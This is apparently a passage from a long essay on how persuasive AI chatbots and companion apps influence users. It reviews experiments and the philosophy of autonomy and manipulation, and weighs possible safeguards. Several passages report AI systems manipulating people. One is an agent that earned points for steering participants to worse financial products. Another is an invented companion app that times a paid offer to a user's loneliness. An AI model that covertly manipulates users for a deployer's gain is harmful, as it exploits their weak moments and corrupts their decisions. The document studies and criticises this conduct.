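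Rahman, Cowan and Desai (*Annie, Are You Okay?*, 2026) asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three unnamed pharmaceutical stocks. Each participant then talked to an AI that argued for one of the six possible rankings, assigned in advance by rotation. For half the participants, the AI connected its arguments to their age, occupation, income and values, but it used the same evidence about the companies for everyone.

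Only 35 per cent of participants changed their ranking without these personal connections, compared with 59 per cent with them. With the connections, participants also moved closer to the AI's ranking, but they did not rate the AI as detectably more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. A company that asked customers to rate its personalised and unpersonalised chatbots would have found almost no difference.

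Participants noticed some influence, as their average rating of how much the AI had influenced them rose from 4.5 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale. But their opinion of the adviser did not match how they used its advice. Those whose first ranking differed most from the AI's moved furthest towards it, partly because they had the most room to move, yet they also judged its ranking less correct.

This result seems to conflict with the tiny effect of personalisation in Hackenburg's experiments. The difference may be because someone's age and income matter more to an investment than to a view on immigration. A 60-year-old has good reason to think about risk differently from a 25-year-old. But the AI would have connected the same person's age and job to whichever of the six rankings it was defending, so the connection gave participants no reason to prefer that ranking. Participants had no way of knowing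 this, but it makes their response look less like good judgement.

The study was small, and no real investments depended on the result. Personalisation did not further change participants' ratings of how likely they were to invest in each company, which suggests that some of the changes in ranking were shallow.

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 British adults spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration with a GPT-5 model that argued for or against it. Participants found the model more persuasive when it agreed with them, but changed their opinions more when it disagreed.

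This makes some sense, because a model that agrees with someone has less to change, and people tend to find arguments for their own side convincing. The study also had no control group that answered the questions twice without talking to an AI. People who give a strong answer the first time often give a milder one the second time anyway, which would look like persuasion by the model that disagreed with them. Still, the study shows that asking people whether a chatbot was persuasive is a poor way to find out which chatbot changed their minds.

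These results refute an inference that some researchers other than the founders of uses and gratifications have drawn from self-reports, that people who know what they want and like what they get have not been misled. To support that inference, a researcher would have to compare people's satisfaction with what they decided, and with what similar people decided when the AI had a different goal or none. The results do not refute the founders themselves, who relied on self-reports mainly for motives and satisfaction. The participants who chose stocks could probably have said accurately that they wanted help with a decision.

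Noticing influence may not protect users much either. In Sabour's experiment, participants making financial decisions were twice as likely to mention signs of a hidden motive when the agent used psychological tactics, but they switched to harmful options just as often. Some may have noticed the signs too late, or mentioned them only because a later question made them think back.

### The case for scepticism

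In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, argues that we can learn little from experiments like these about how much AI will change the world. He accepts that the persuasion is real, citing studies from election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland in which conversations with AI changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video advertisements did. He also accepts the finding in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that chatbots could outdo experienced campaigners at persuading people to give money.

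He argues that persuading someone who is already listening is the easy part. Experimenters pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to compete for people's attention with everything else they could be doing, and then change views they may have held for years.

Ben Tappin and Kobi Hackenburg, who led the *Science* study, describe attention as a "critical bottleneck" in their paper. They cite preliminary evidence that the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to bring about in ordinary life. They add that there may be psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, and that nobody knows how long developers can keep paying for larger models.

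A chatbot's effect on the electorate depends heavily on how many voters talk to it, as a rough calculation shows. If a campaign's chatbot moves opinion by 9.4 points, as the average conversation did, and 40 per cent of the effect remains a month later, the people who talked to it will still have moved by 3.8 points. If they make up 2 per cent of voters, a figure invented for this example but not obviously too low, the average opinion of the electorate would move by less than 0.1 points.

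Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Simon reports that Zhongren Chen and colleagues calculated that persuading one voter with AI would cost between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. This saving is useful for a campaign, but much smaller than one might expect from a technology that can hold a conversation for almost nothing.

Political persuasion also meets opposition that is missing from an experiment in which participants hear one side for nine minutes and then answer a question. Voters hear from the other party the same evening, and they talk to the family and friends whose influence Lazarsfeld's researchers found so important. AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of large-scale malicious persuasion using conversational AI.

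The sceptics' case is strong for election campaigns but much weaker for the nurse. She opened the chatbot herself and asked for advice, as people do in a large share of their messages to ChatGPT, so it already has her attention. She may return the next day, and nobody from a rival college is in the conversation to object. In the calculation above, the campaign reaches 2 per cent of people, while the chatbot reaches 100 per cent of the users who ask it about careers.

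Experiments can also understate influence. Researchers cannot ethically try to cause people serious harm, and they rarely have more than one session with each participant. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with health conditions that might make the study distressing. A commercial chatbot isn't limited to one session, and some of its users are ill or in distress.

### What this means for the efficacy argument

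The sceptical case gives a reason to think that some safeguards are unnecessary, because most people will never talk to a persuasive chatbot. But the efficacy argument depends on people resisting persuasion, and a voter who never opens a campaign's chatbot has not resisted its arguments. The sceptical case also applies better to politics than to commerce, and hardly at all to products that people already consult every day.

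People who do have the conversation partly resist persuasion. Many of Sabour's participants kept to a good choice, and the health chatbot in Akbulut's study sometimes did worse than a set of cards. But active users often moved towards whatever goal the researchers had given the AI, even while asking questions, comparing options and pursuing their own purposes, so being active was not enough to protect them.

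There is less evidence on whether the influence was unwanted. People may be glad to have changed their minds, and refusing ever to be persuaded is no more rational than believing everything. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted two months. Many of those people might endorse the change if asked. By contrast, the participants who repeatedly tried to say goodbye had made their wishes clear, and probably few of Sabour's participants would be pleased to learn that the agent had earned points for steering them to a worse product. Most of the other experiments measured the change in participants but not whether they welcomed it.

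Opponents of safeguards can still argue that the effects are small for a particular product, or that a particular rule would not reduce them, but they need evidence about that product or rule. The general observation that users are active is not enough, because the participants in these experiments were active too.

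## Can someone who chooses actively still be manipulated?

A man who lives alone opens a companion app most evenings because he finds it comforting. He chose it after trying two others. He knows that it is software and that the company behind it sells subscriptions. One night the software infers from his messages that he is lonelier than usual. Just before midnight it sends, "I've loved tonight and I don't want it to end," with an offer of unlimited conversation for $15 a month. The price is accurate, and he can cancel at any time. He subscribes. He does not know that the software picked that moment because lonely people are more likely to pay.

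The man in this invented example is active by any reasonable definition. He picked the app for a purpose of his own, and nobody threatened him or misdescribed the product. A defender of the company could say that he bought something he wanted, and a critic could say that the company manipulated him. To decide between them, we need to know what makes a choice someone's own and what makes an influence manipulative, and philosophers disagree about both.

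### Wanting to want it

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires to do something from desires about one's own desires. An addict may want a drug and also want the craving to have no hold over him. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he would rather not act on. On a hierarchical account of autonomy, a person's choice is their own if it comes from a desire they want to act on. Frankfurt was writing about free will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, but later writers adopted his view as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account.

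The man with the companion app could easily pass this test. He wants the subscription, and he is glad to be someone who spends quiet evenings talking to the app, because it helps him sleep. If he were ashamed of the habit and wished he would ring his sister instead, he would be more like the addict.

The man might also have mixed feelings without being any less autonomous. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, imagines a sprinter whom spectators have tricked before by shouting at the starting line. A shout gives her a brief wish not to run, but she has a policy of ignoring such shouts, so she starts. Mele does not see how the brief wish makes her running any less autonomous. He adds that the case might be very different if she judged it best not to run and could not control her desire to start. Similarly, a passing qualm about $15 would not show that the man's purchase was any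 less his own. It would be more worrying if he had resolved never to buy from the app at night and could not stick to it.

Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires and instead required, among other things, that they be able to ask themselves whether they do. This is more realistic, since few people examine their desires before buying a subscription. He also thought that an autonomous person could want almost anything, including to live at someone else's command. So the man's preference for software over people, even if it is sad, does not show that he lacks autonomy.

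The main weakness of the hierarchical account is that someone else can shape both levels of desire. Suppose that for months the software had given its warmest replies on nights when the man said he had turned down an invitation, because doing so kept people using the app. He now wants to stay in, and he is pleased to be someone who prefers it. Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that moving to a higher level of desire can never guarantee autonomy, since manipulation may have produced the higher-level desire too.

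### How the want arose

Historical accounts deal with this problem by asking where a desire came from. Mele quotes the conditions that John Christman proposed in 1991, which in plainer words are these:

1. The person did not resist the way the desire developed when he paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if he had paid attention.
2. His lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
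3. His reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

The man paid no attention to how he came to want the subscription, so we have to ask what he would have done if he had. Suppose he would have closed the offer and thought about it in the morning if he had known the software waited until he was at his lowest. Then he fails Christman's test, even though he wanted the subscription and was content to want it. If he would have shrugged and said that every shop tries to catch its customers in the right mood, he may pass both tests.

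In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, Mele used an example of two philosophers to show why the history of a person's values matters. Ann works very hard because of values she developed over her life. Her colleague Beth is more relaxed until their dean has her brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. The two women now have the same desires at every level, and Beth is as happy with hers as Ann is. Most people would still say that Ann's devotion to work is her own and that Beth's, at least at first, is not. A hierarchical account has trouble explaining the difference, because it considers only the desires the women have now.

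One might object that a desire can be a person's own even if she dislikes its history. If a surgeon discovers that she first took up medicine to please a father she now can't stand, it would be odd to conclude that her career isn't hers. Christman can reply that his test depends on whether she would have resisted the desire as it developed, not on whether she now regrets its origin. She can also decide afresh whether to stay in medicine. Likewise, if the man learns about the timing the next morning and keeps the subscription after thinking it over, that decision may be autonomous even if his midnight decision was not.

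It is harder to say how much interference with reflection makes someone fail the test. Christman (2025), in his notes for the encyclopedia, mentions conditions that "effectively prevent reflection altogether" and says it is unclear whether these conditions apply to the victims of oppression whom philosophers usually imagine. An affectionate message at midnight interferes far less. If only extreme interference counts, the man fails only if he would have resisted had he paid attention, and another user who received the same message might pass. Regulators then could not tell which users had acted autonomously just from what the company did.

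### Hidden influence

Manipulation is something one party does to another, so an account of it has to consider the company as well as the user. A company can manipulate users even when they make the choice themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Sarah Buss points out that manipulation typically relies on the target making a choice. She concludes that it does not undermine autonomy, and that what is wrong with it has little to do with autonomy. One can accept her observation without her conclusion, because people who choose on false information are less able to achieve their own ends. Massimo Renzo thinks the target's choosing is central to the wrong, since the manipulator uses a person's own ability to act for reasons to serve the manipulator's ends.

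*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. One of the paper's examples is close to the companion app. A psychiatrist's advertisement on a health website is probably harmless, but showing it only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst, would be manipulative.

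On this account, the company manipulated the man. He knew that it wanted to sell him something, but not that it had detected his loneliness and was using it. Susser and colleagues would call this manipulation even if the subscription turned out to be good for him, because they think manipulation harms the process of deciding, whatever the result. They compare it to a person losing a bad habit overnight, who would be happy but might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed him.

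The usual counterexamples are cases of open manipulation. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows one from Anne Barnhill. A father who does not want his daughter to visit New York tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion. One is a recovering alcoholic, and the other keeps drinking in front of her and offering her drinks, openly hoping she will relapse. Nothing is hidden in either case, but most people would call both manipulative.

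Susser and colleagues reply that people who tempt others or make them feel guilty are usually trying to hide it and failing. They add that a person who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other fact. A clumsy salesman may be trying and failing to hide his influence, but the colleague in Gorin's example isn't trying to hide anything. Knowing the colleague's plan also does little to help an alcoholic who is craving a drink.

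Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden to succeed, whether it happened depends partly on how alert the victim was. He fears that governments would respond by telling the public to be more careful, because this is easier than restraining companies. The objection is slightly unfair to Susser and colleagues, who allow that a failed attempt is still an attempt to manipulate. They also want less surveillance of users, and say that notifying people is not enough. But Klenk is right that a company could use their definition to defend itself. It could state in its terms that it times offers according to mood, then argue that nothing was hidden.

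### Careless influence

Klenk's own view is that manipulation is careless influence. Someone manipulates you if they try to get you to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows you any reasons you may have for doing so. They may still care whether you have such reasons. Parents often care whether a small child has good reasons to go to bed, but they may still use whatever method works. Whether they are manipulating the child depends on why they chose that method.

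To apply this to an app, Klenk suggests asking why its designers chose a notification. A meditation app might send a reminder because it shows people why it would be good to pause, or because it makes them open the app more often. We can ask whether the companion company would have sent the man the midnight message even if he could learn nothing from it about whether a subscription was worth having. If the company chose the message because it sold more subscriptions, it would have sent it anyway, and so it manipulated him. This would still be manipulation if the company had disclosed the practice in its terms or if he had noticed what was going on.

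However, Klenk's account makes much ordinary commerce manipulative. Suppose the company instead sends a clear and accurate comparison of the free and paid versions, but only because tests show that this sells best. It would send a picture of a puppy if that sold more. The man gets exactly the information he needs, but the company doesn't care whether he does, so on this account it has manipulated him.

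Klenk accepts that many economic interactions will count as manipulative, and replies that manipulation need not be wrong. This is consistent, but it means a critic of the midnight message has to explain what else is wrong with it. One answer is that indifference is risky, because a company that sends a fair comparison only to increase sales has no reason to keep doing so when something worse sells better. That is a reason to watch the company, but not an objection to the comparison itself.

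### Too little reflection

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) defines manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's choice that does not "sufficiently" involve their ability to reflect and deliberate. Sunstein keeps the word "sufficiently" because without it the definition might cover a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice, or a government that uses graphic films to stop people texting while driving. The test is objective, so a person's own opinion of how carefully they decided would not settle whether they were manipulated.

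On this account, manipulation comes in degrees, and the midnight message is a fairly clear case. It makes the man feel wanted and then offers him something to buy. He can still read the price and think about it, so the message does not completely bypass reflection in the way people imagine subliminal advertising would. Sunstein thinks the ethical objection is stronger when manipulators are serving themselves, as the company certainly was, and when they succeed in bypassing a person's judgement.

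One objection is that many good influences require no reflection. Klenk argues that we often have excellent reasons for unreflective thoughts and feelings. If the app simply wished the man goodnight, it would be absurd to complain that it had not encouraged him to deliberate. Sunstein has a good reply, because his definition covers only attempts to influence choices. He says that taking someone to lunch to cheer them up is not manipulation unless you are also trying to influence a decision. By that definition, the app's affection could be manipulative only if it were also meant to influence a decision, such as whether to buy something.

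Sunstein admits in a footnote that properly automatic judgements, such as being attracted to a food or a person, also complicate his definition. Someone who used vivid images to change whom you were attracted to might be manipulating you, even though nobody expects people to deliberate about attraction. This matters for companion apps because much of their influence is on whom, or what, people feel close to.

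People can also reflect a great deal and still be manipulated. In Shakespeare's play, Iago wants Othello to believe that his wife is unfaithful, so he arranges the evidence that Othello weighs. Sunstein could reply that deliberating on rigged evidence does not give someone a fair chance to decide for himself. That seems right, but then we cannot judge whether someone was manipulated only by how much he reflected. We also need to know whether the manipulator corrupted the evidence.

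The accounts give different verdicts when we vary the case. These are applications of the definitions, and their defenders might dispute some of them.

| What the company does | Manipulation for Susser and colleagues? | For Klenk? | For Sunstein? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly times a loving message and an offer for when he is lonely | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Does the same, but tells him clearly each time | No | Yes | Less so |
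| Sends an accurate comparison of plans, only because it sells | No | Yes | No |
| Secretly selects true but misleading facts and invites him to think them over | Yes, if this exploits a weakness | Yes | Only if rigged evidence counts against reflection |

On all three accounts, the original message is wrong or at least suspect. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk summarise a chapter in which Barnhill argues that philosophers should not get stuck on definitions. When people call an online influence manipulative, we should find out what worries them about it and whether that worry is justified. In this case, people might object to the secrecy, the indifference to the man's reasons or the use of a weak moment. A rule against one of these would not necessarily prevent the others.

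### If nobody at the company intended it

Each of the definitions refers to someone's intention or aim. But perhaps no one at the company decided to target lonely people. Engineers may have set the software to increase subscriptions, and it learned that affectionate late-night messages worked well on users who wrote in a certain way.

Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that accounts of manipulation based on intentions fit such cases badly. He imagines Alice, who scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties, grows unhappy about her evenings at home, sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. The algorithm had learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs. If a friend had happened to invite her at the same moment, she might have decided just as badly, but nobody would accuse the friend of manipulating her.

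Jessica Pepp and colleagues explain the difference without mentioning intentions. On their view, an influence can be manipulative only if it occurs partly because it tends to affect people in that way. The friend would have sent the invitation whatever mood Alice was in, whereas the algorithm showed her the advertisement because it works on people in her mood. The midnight message also meets this condition. Graff likes the approach but thinks it is often impossible to explain what a complex algorithm does. He proposes asking instead whether the company's influence predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and whether the company could refrain from it. If the answer to both is yes, there is a moral objection to the influence, much as there is to negligent driving.

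This would stop the companion company from excusing itself by saying that the software found the tactic on its own. However, Graff's view depends on the claim that the influence endangers users' autonomy, whereas a rule against deliberate deception does not. He thinks influence can endanger autonomy by leading people to act on things that are not good reasons, or on reasons that have little to do with their wider plans. In the man's case, it would matter whether the subscription fits the life he is trying to build in the evenings or only how he felt at midnight.

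### When the persuader gives only good reasons

So far the company has used affection and timing. Suppose it drops the affection and gives the man only true and relevant reasons, and he weighs them well. In 2024 Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas argued that rational persuasion can also wrong people, and that the internet makes this more likely. Many philosophers treat rational persuasion as the harmless alternative to manipulation.

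They define rational persuasion strictly, so that nobody can object that it includes manipulation. You rationally persuade someone if you get them to adopt an attitude only by giving them reasons for it, they adopt it because they recognise some of those reasons, and you intend all this. A reason has to be a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, and you have to state it openly. This excludes lies, threats, bribes and subliminal images.

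Mitchell and Douglas then collect five features that philosophers have used to explain why manipulation and coercion are wrong, when they are. The influence may interfere with someone's autonomy, lead them into a mistake, treat them as less than an equal, harm them, or come from someone who has no business trying to influence them on that subject. Mitchell and Douglas assume that each of these is wrong and look for cases of rational persuasion that have at least one of them.

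One kind of case is a message tailored to its audience. Claudia Mills described a politician who talks about jobs to conservative workers, expresses support for gay rights to a gay and lesbian group, and mentions his planned cuts to AIDS research only to people worried about the deficit. Mills thought this acceptable because nobody can discuss everything at every meeting. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he chooses topics by what will win votes, not by what matters most to his listeners. His listeners may wrongly assume he has nothing important to say about the subjects he avoids. Online, a persuader can also choose an audience to suit the message. The companion company could tell the man that subscribers get longer conversations, which he would enjoy, but tell only investors that most subscribers cancel within a month.

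Rational persuasion can also be wrong because of who offers it and when. Mitchell and Douglas imagine Bertha, who has just found out she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, immediately gives her excellent reasons for one option without being asked. This may make it harder for Bertha to work out what she thinks, and it implies she needs Alice to do it for her. Advice that comes after she has decided can be worse, because it implies she got it wrong. Online, an algorithm can show Bertha a stranger's arguments because her browsing suggests she is pregnant, even if she has avoided asking anyone.

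It is less clear that this applies to the companion app, since the man opened it himself. But he wanted comfort, not arguments about how to organise his evenings. If he said he was deciding whether to move nearer to his sister, and the app responded with reasons to rely on it instead, the company would be interfering in a decision where it had no proper role. Whether agreeing to such influence in advance would change this is a question about consent.

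Finally, a persuader can use true statements to make someone believe something false. Daphne knows that the corner shop is unexpectedly closed, but she wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it is a weekday, that the shop is normally open at this hour, and that none of the shop's customers he spoke to today mentioned a closure. All of this is true and is real evidence, so Charles reasons well but still walks to a closed shop. A companion app could do something similar by reminding the man that it is nearly midnight, that his sister goes to bed early, and that none of his friends has written today. He might conclude that he has nobody to ring, even if he told the app last month that his sister had said to call at any hour.

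Mitchell and Douglas think that weak but genuine evidence can have a large effect. They cite an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues on belief in the scientific consensus about climate change. Telling people that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming had no net effect when the researchers also showed them a petition against the idea with 31,000 supposed signatories. That number is large on its own but small compared with the number of scientists in the world. People were not foolish to treat the petition as some evidence, but they gave it far too much weight.

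One might object that Daphne is deceiving Charles, and that nobody who praises rational persuasion has this in mind. The same could be said of the politician. Perhaps we should call persuasion rational only if the persuader leaves out nothing important. We could then keep the idea that rational persuasion is harmless, but we could not use it to show that rational users are safe, because Charles cannot tell from the reasons he hears whether Daphne has left anything out. The objection also does not cover Alice's case, since she may be honest.

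Mitchell and Douglas say only that there is a moral objection to such persuasion, which other considerations may outweigh. For example, few people would complain if someone's honest but intrusive arguments persuaded the man to see a doctor about chest pains. Their argument also covers only persuaders who have intentions, and they leave open whether software can wrong anyone by itself. In the companion case, the argument therefore applies only if a person or company intended the persuasion.

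Still, the argument shows why users might need protection even if they are rational. A rational person responds well to the reasons he has, but he does not control which reasons someone shows him, when they arrive or whether the persuader has the right to offer them. In some cases the persuader relies on his rationality. Daphne's plan, for example, would fail if Charles ignored evidence.

### Weak users or bad conduct

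Justifying some safeguards therefore requires assuming that users judge badly or cannot control themselves, while others can be justified by what the persuader does. The rules below are invented, and the table gives the simplest justification for each.

| Rule for the companion company | What it assumes about users | What it assumes about the company |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users when an inferred mood triggered an offer | They can make use of the information | It hides a fact that matters to them |
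| Do not use inferred loneliness to time offers | Nothing about how easily they give in | It tries to profit from people's low moments |
| Do not use selected truths to create a false belief | Nothing about how well they reason | It knows, or should know, that the belief is false |
| Delay purchases made after 11 p.m. until morning | Many of them judge worse at night | Nothing |
| Limit what an adult can spend each month | Some of them cannot limit themselves | Nothing |

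The rule about loneliness can rest on what the company is trying to do, so unlike the last two, it does not require users to have a weakness that can be exploited. A company that waits until people are lonely to sell them things does wrong even if most of them ignore the offer, just as a pickpocket does wrong by reaching into an empty pocket. The disclosure rule even depends on users being fairly competent, since there is little point in informing people who cannot use the information.

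The claim that users are active and rational is a serious objection to the late-night delay and the spending limit. If adults make good decisions late at night, the delay is a nuisance, and even if some do not, it also restricts those who do. The claim is a much weaker objection to the other rules. If users are active and rational, the company's tactics may rarely succeed, which would make a rule less urgent, but it would not follow that the company is entitled to use them.

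A wrong by the persuader is not always enough to justify a law. Sunstein points out that manipulation is everywhere, including in friendships and family life, and often does little or no harm. He thinks the burdens of regulating it in general would far outweigh the benefits. Legislators would therefore need evidence about how often companies use a tactic, how much people lose by it, and whether a rule would also catch harmless messages. That evidence would include facts about users, such as how many lonely people buy subscriptions they later regret. But the legislators would not have to show that those people were irrational or had stopped making their own choices.

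## What other assumptions about users could safeguards rest on?

There are good reasons to doubt that users are gullible, even though this is the obvious alternative to assuming that they are rational. If lawmakers assumed gullibility, they could justify almost any rule for companion apps or careers chatbots, including purchase delays and spending limits. But they would also insult the people the rules protect, which is the complaint behind the respect argument.

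Scholars have developed at least four other views of users. A useful view should support safeguards without treating users as fools. It should also help distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence, since few people want to ban all advice and advertising.

### Worrying about other people

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, people's tendency to expect a persuasive message to influence others more than themselves. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese planes dropped leaflets over a unit of Black American soldiers with white officers on Iwo Jima. The message was that the soldiers should not risk their lives for white men. The army withdrew the unit the next day. Davison knew of no evidence that the leaflets had affected the soldiers, but someone evidently feared they would.

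Bryant Paul and colleagues pooled 32 studies in 2000 and found the same tendency. It matters for policy because, in several studies, people who saw a bigger gap between the media's influence on others and on themselves were more willing to censor pornography or violent programmes.

If everyone thinks that other people are easier to influence than they are themselves (the third-person effect), some of them must be wrong. They may be overestimating the influence on others or underestimating the influence on themselves. Many participants in Sabour's experiment found an adviser helpful while it steered them towards a bad choice, which suggests that the second mistake is common. The third-person effect is therefore equal reason to distrust a politician who says that a chatbot could fool the public but never her and a user who is certain that nothing has influenced him.

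People have had similar fears about one new medium after another. Livingstone lists comics, cinema, radio, television, video games and the internet, and cites Kirsten Drotner's observation that people forget each panic once they are used to the medium that caused it. According to Drotner, panics usually begin with calls for censorship or age limits and end with tolerance and lessons in media literacy. Livingstone adds that these panics often reveal middle-class disapproval of how working-class people live and bring up their children.

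The most famous story of a gullible audience is also weaker evidence of gullibility than it seems. In October 1938, an American radio drama presented a Martian invasion as news reports. In Livingstone's account, it terrified about a million listeners, but another five million stayed calm. Some looked out of the window or tried another station, and others realised that the Martians could not have advanced so far within a 45-minute programme. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow later argued that even one million was far too high, and that newspapers had exaggerated the panic because they competed with radio for advertising.

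This history is a good reason to ask for evidence before regulating a new medium. It does not show that fears about AI are exaggerated, because AI can change what it says next based on how a user reacts, which a comic could not do. As Livingstone says, a fear can be justified even if it is less new than people suppose.

### Bounded rationality

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people have too little time, information and mental capacity to compare every option, so they look for one that is good enough. He called this bounded rationality. The nurse, for example, doesn't have time to compare every course in the country before choosing one. Tversky and Kahneman, whose disease experiment Lidsky discusses, later showed that people's mental shortcuts can fail in predictable ways, so others can anticipate these mistakes and profit from them.

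Designers can influence users' choices in many ways. Brenncke's *Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law* mentions the position, size and colour of a "Buy" button, preselected options, claims of scarcity, and the number of steps it takes to cancel a subscription. Research increasingly shows that such details can significantly affect what people choose.

Suppose the chatbot tells the nurse that only two places are left on the course. Hurrying is usually sensible then, because a course that is nearly full is probably popular and may soon be unavailable. If the company made up the number, the same shortcut leads her to pay before she has compared the fees. *Autonomy and the social dilemma of online manipulative behavior* (Botes, 2022) uses alleged scarcity as an example of manipulation. The buyer can still consider what the product offers, but only under time pressure and without being able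 to check how many are left.

On this view, the nurse still has her own aims but may choose poor ways to pursue them, and a safeguard can help her achieve what she wants. Lawmakers could ban false claims of scarcity and pre-ticked boxes, give buyers a few days to change their minds, and require companies to make cancelling as easy as subscribing.

Saying that people make predictable mistakes need not be condescending, since, as Lidsky points out, experts and officials make them too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has found that simple rules can match or beat elaborate calculation in environments that suit them. Herbert Simon compared the mind and its environment to the blades of a pair of scissors, because neither explains behaviour by itself. If a sensible rule fails because a company has created a misleading environment, the company is more to blame than the user.

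The main drawback is that officials may treat unusual tastes as mistakes, because the list of known biases is long enough that they can find one to fit almost any choice they dislike. Someone who pays extra to get an answer tonight may be giving in to impatience that she will regret, or she may value her time that evening.

Bounded rationality alone also cannot distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence. Every menu has to list something first, and good teachers use vivid examples because pupils remember them, but neither is necessarily manipulative. One possible further test is whether a cue still indicates what people rely on it to indicate. The invented shortage fails this test, but the companion app's midnight offer is harder to judge, because only the affection could count as a false cue.

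### Situational vulnerability

Protective rules often single out groups such as children, old people or people with a mental illness. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object that such lists are never complete and that the groups overlap. They describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which group's rules should apply. Lists also miss changes in people's lives, since someone who was coping well may become easy to exploit after a divorce or a diagnosis. Officials may also use a label such as "vulnerable" as a reason to ignore what a person says she needs.

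*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) argues that most if not all consumers are potentially vulnerable in digital markets. It starts from Joel Anderson's definition, on which a person is vulnerable to the extent that she cannot prevent things that would undermine what matters to her. If a company has a profile of which arguments work on each customer, all its customers are potentially vulnerable, even if it never uses the profile. They become actually vulnerable when the company uses the profile against them.

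One of their examples is Pokémon Go, a free game in which players walk around with their phones to catch virtual creatures. Players can pay small sums for incubators, which hatch eggs as the players walk. Its developer, Niantic, can change which creatures the eggs contain and see whether players buy more incubators. It can then announce a short event with popular creatures and a bulk discount on incubators. The players need not have belonged to any vulnerable group beforehand, because the company can learn what makes them spend by experimenting on them.

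On this view, people govern themselves better in some situations than in others, and a seller who controls the situation can threaten their autonomy. Helberger and colleagues therefore doubt that more information will protect users. They cite court documents suggesting that even Google employees who worked on the company's privacy settings often failed to understand them. They want regulators to change default settings, make it easier to switch services, and ban some practices, such as using psychological profiles to put emotional pressure on people to buy.

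This picture is less condescending than a list of weak groups, because it includes lawmakers and professors too. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) finds that "most, if not all, consumers" may increasingly experience vulnerability. But Helberger and colleagues go too far when they call digital vulnerability "a universal state of defencelessness". Many participants in the experiments kept to a good choice, and calling everyone defenceless is still condescending. Helberger and colleagues are more careful when they say that nobody is completely immune to persuasion, though some people are at much greater risk than others.

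The concept's main weakness is its breadth. If everyone is vulnerable, it is harder to explain why anyone needs special help, and Alyson Cole has objected that treating vulnerability as universal can obscure the needs of particular groups. As a compromise, Xu and colleagues propose that group membership should be a reason for extra care but never the only reason for a restriction. They would keep stronger protection for children, because a child might learn to expect the wrong things from relationships over thousands of ordinary conversations, even if no single conversation showed a warning sign.

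Protecting people according to their situation can also require monitoring them. To recognise that a user is lonely, a chatbot has to look for signs of it, which is how the companion company timed its offer. Xu and colleagues would allow a system to infer only what it needs for its response and make those inferences expire. They also want companion apps to detect growing attachment and "intervene gently and early", even though the user may feel nothing is wrong. The man who talks to his app every evening might not mind one suggestion that he ring his sister, but he could reasonably find a weekly reminder patronising. A rule against using loneliness to sell things avoids both problems, because the company can obey it without monitoring anybody.

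Situational vulnerability comes closer than the other three pictures to identifying manipulation. Helberger and colleagues think a practice becomes unfair when a seller targets people's vulnerabilities to get them to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. That test alone might cover a bookseller who knows that a customer can't resist detective stories and talks him into buying a very good one. But they are also concerned with influence that the consumer "all things considered, does not condone" and cannot prevent. The bookseller's customer would probably condone the recommendation, while the man with the companion app might not condone the midnight offer if he knew about the timing. They advise lawmakers to avoid the word "manipulation" because it implies intent, and they think the law should judge a system by its design.

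### Relational autonomy

Suppose two nurses ask the same chatbot whether to retrain. One also talks to a colleague who took the course and to a sister who will tell her if retraining sounds like a bad idea. The other moved to town last month and asks only the chatbot. They may think equally hard and be equally satisfied with the advice, but the second nurse is less likely to discover that it was one-sided.

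Philosophers who hold relational views of autonomy think such differences matter. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several of these views in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). These views all start from the idea that relationships and social position shape who people are. On weaker versions, people need others to help them develop the skills of self-government, such as the confidence to disagree, while on stronger versions, social conditions are part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana, for example, thinks a woman who willingly lives under her husband's control is not autonomous, even if she has thought about the arrangement and approves of it. Dworkin's view allows that such a choice could be autonomous.

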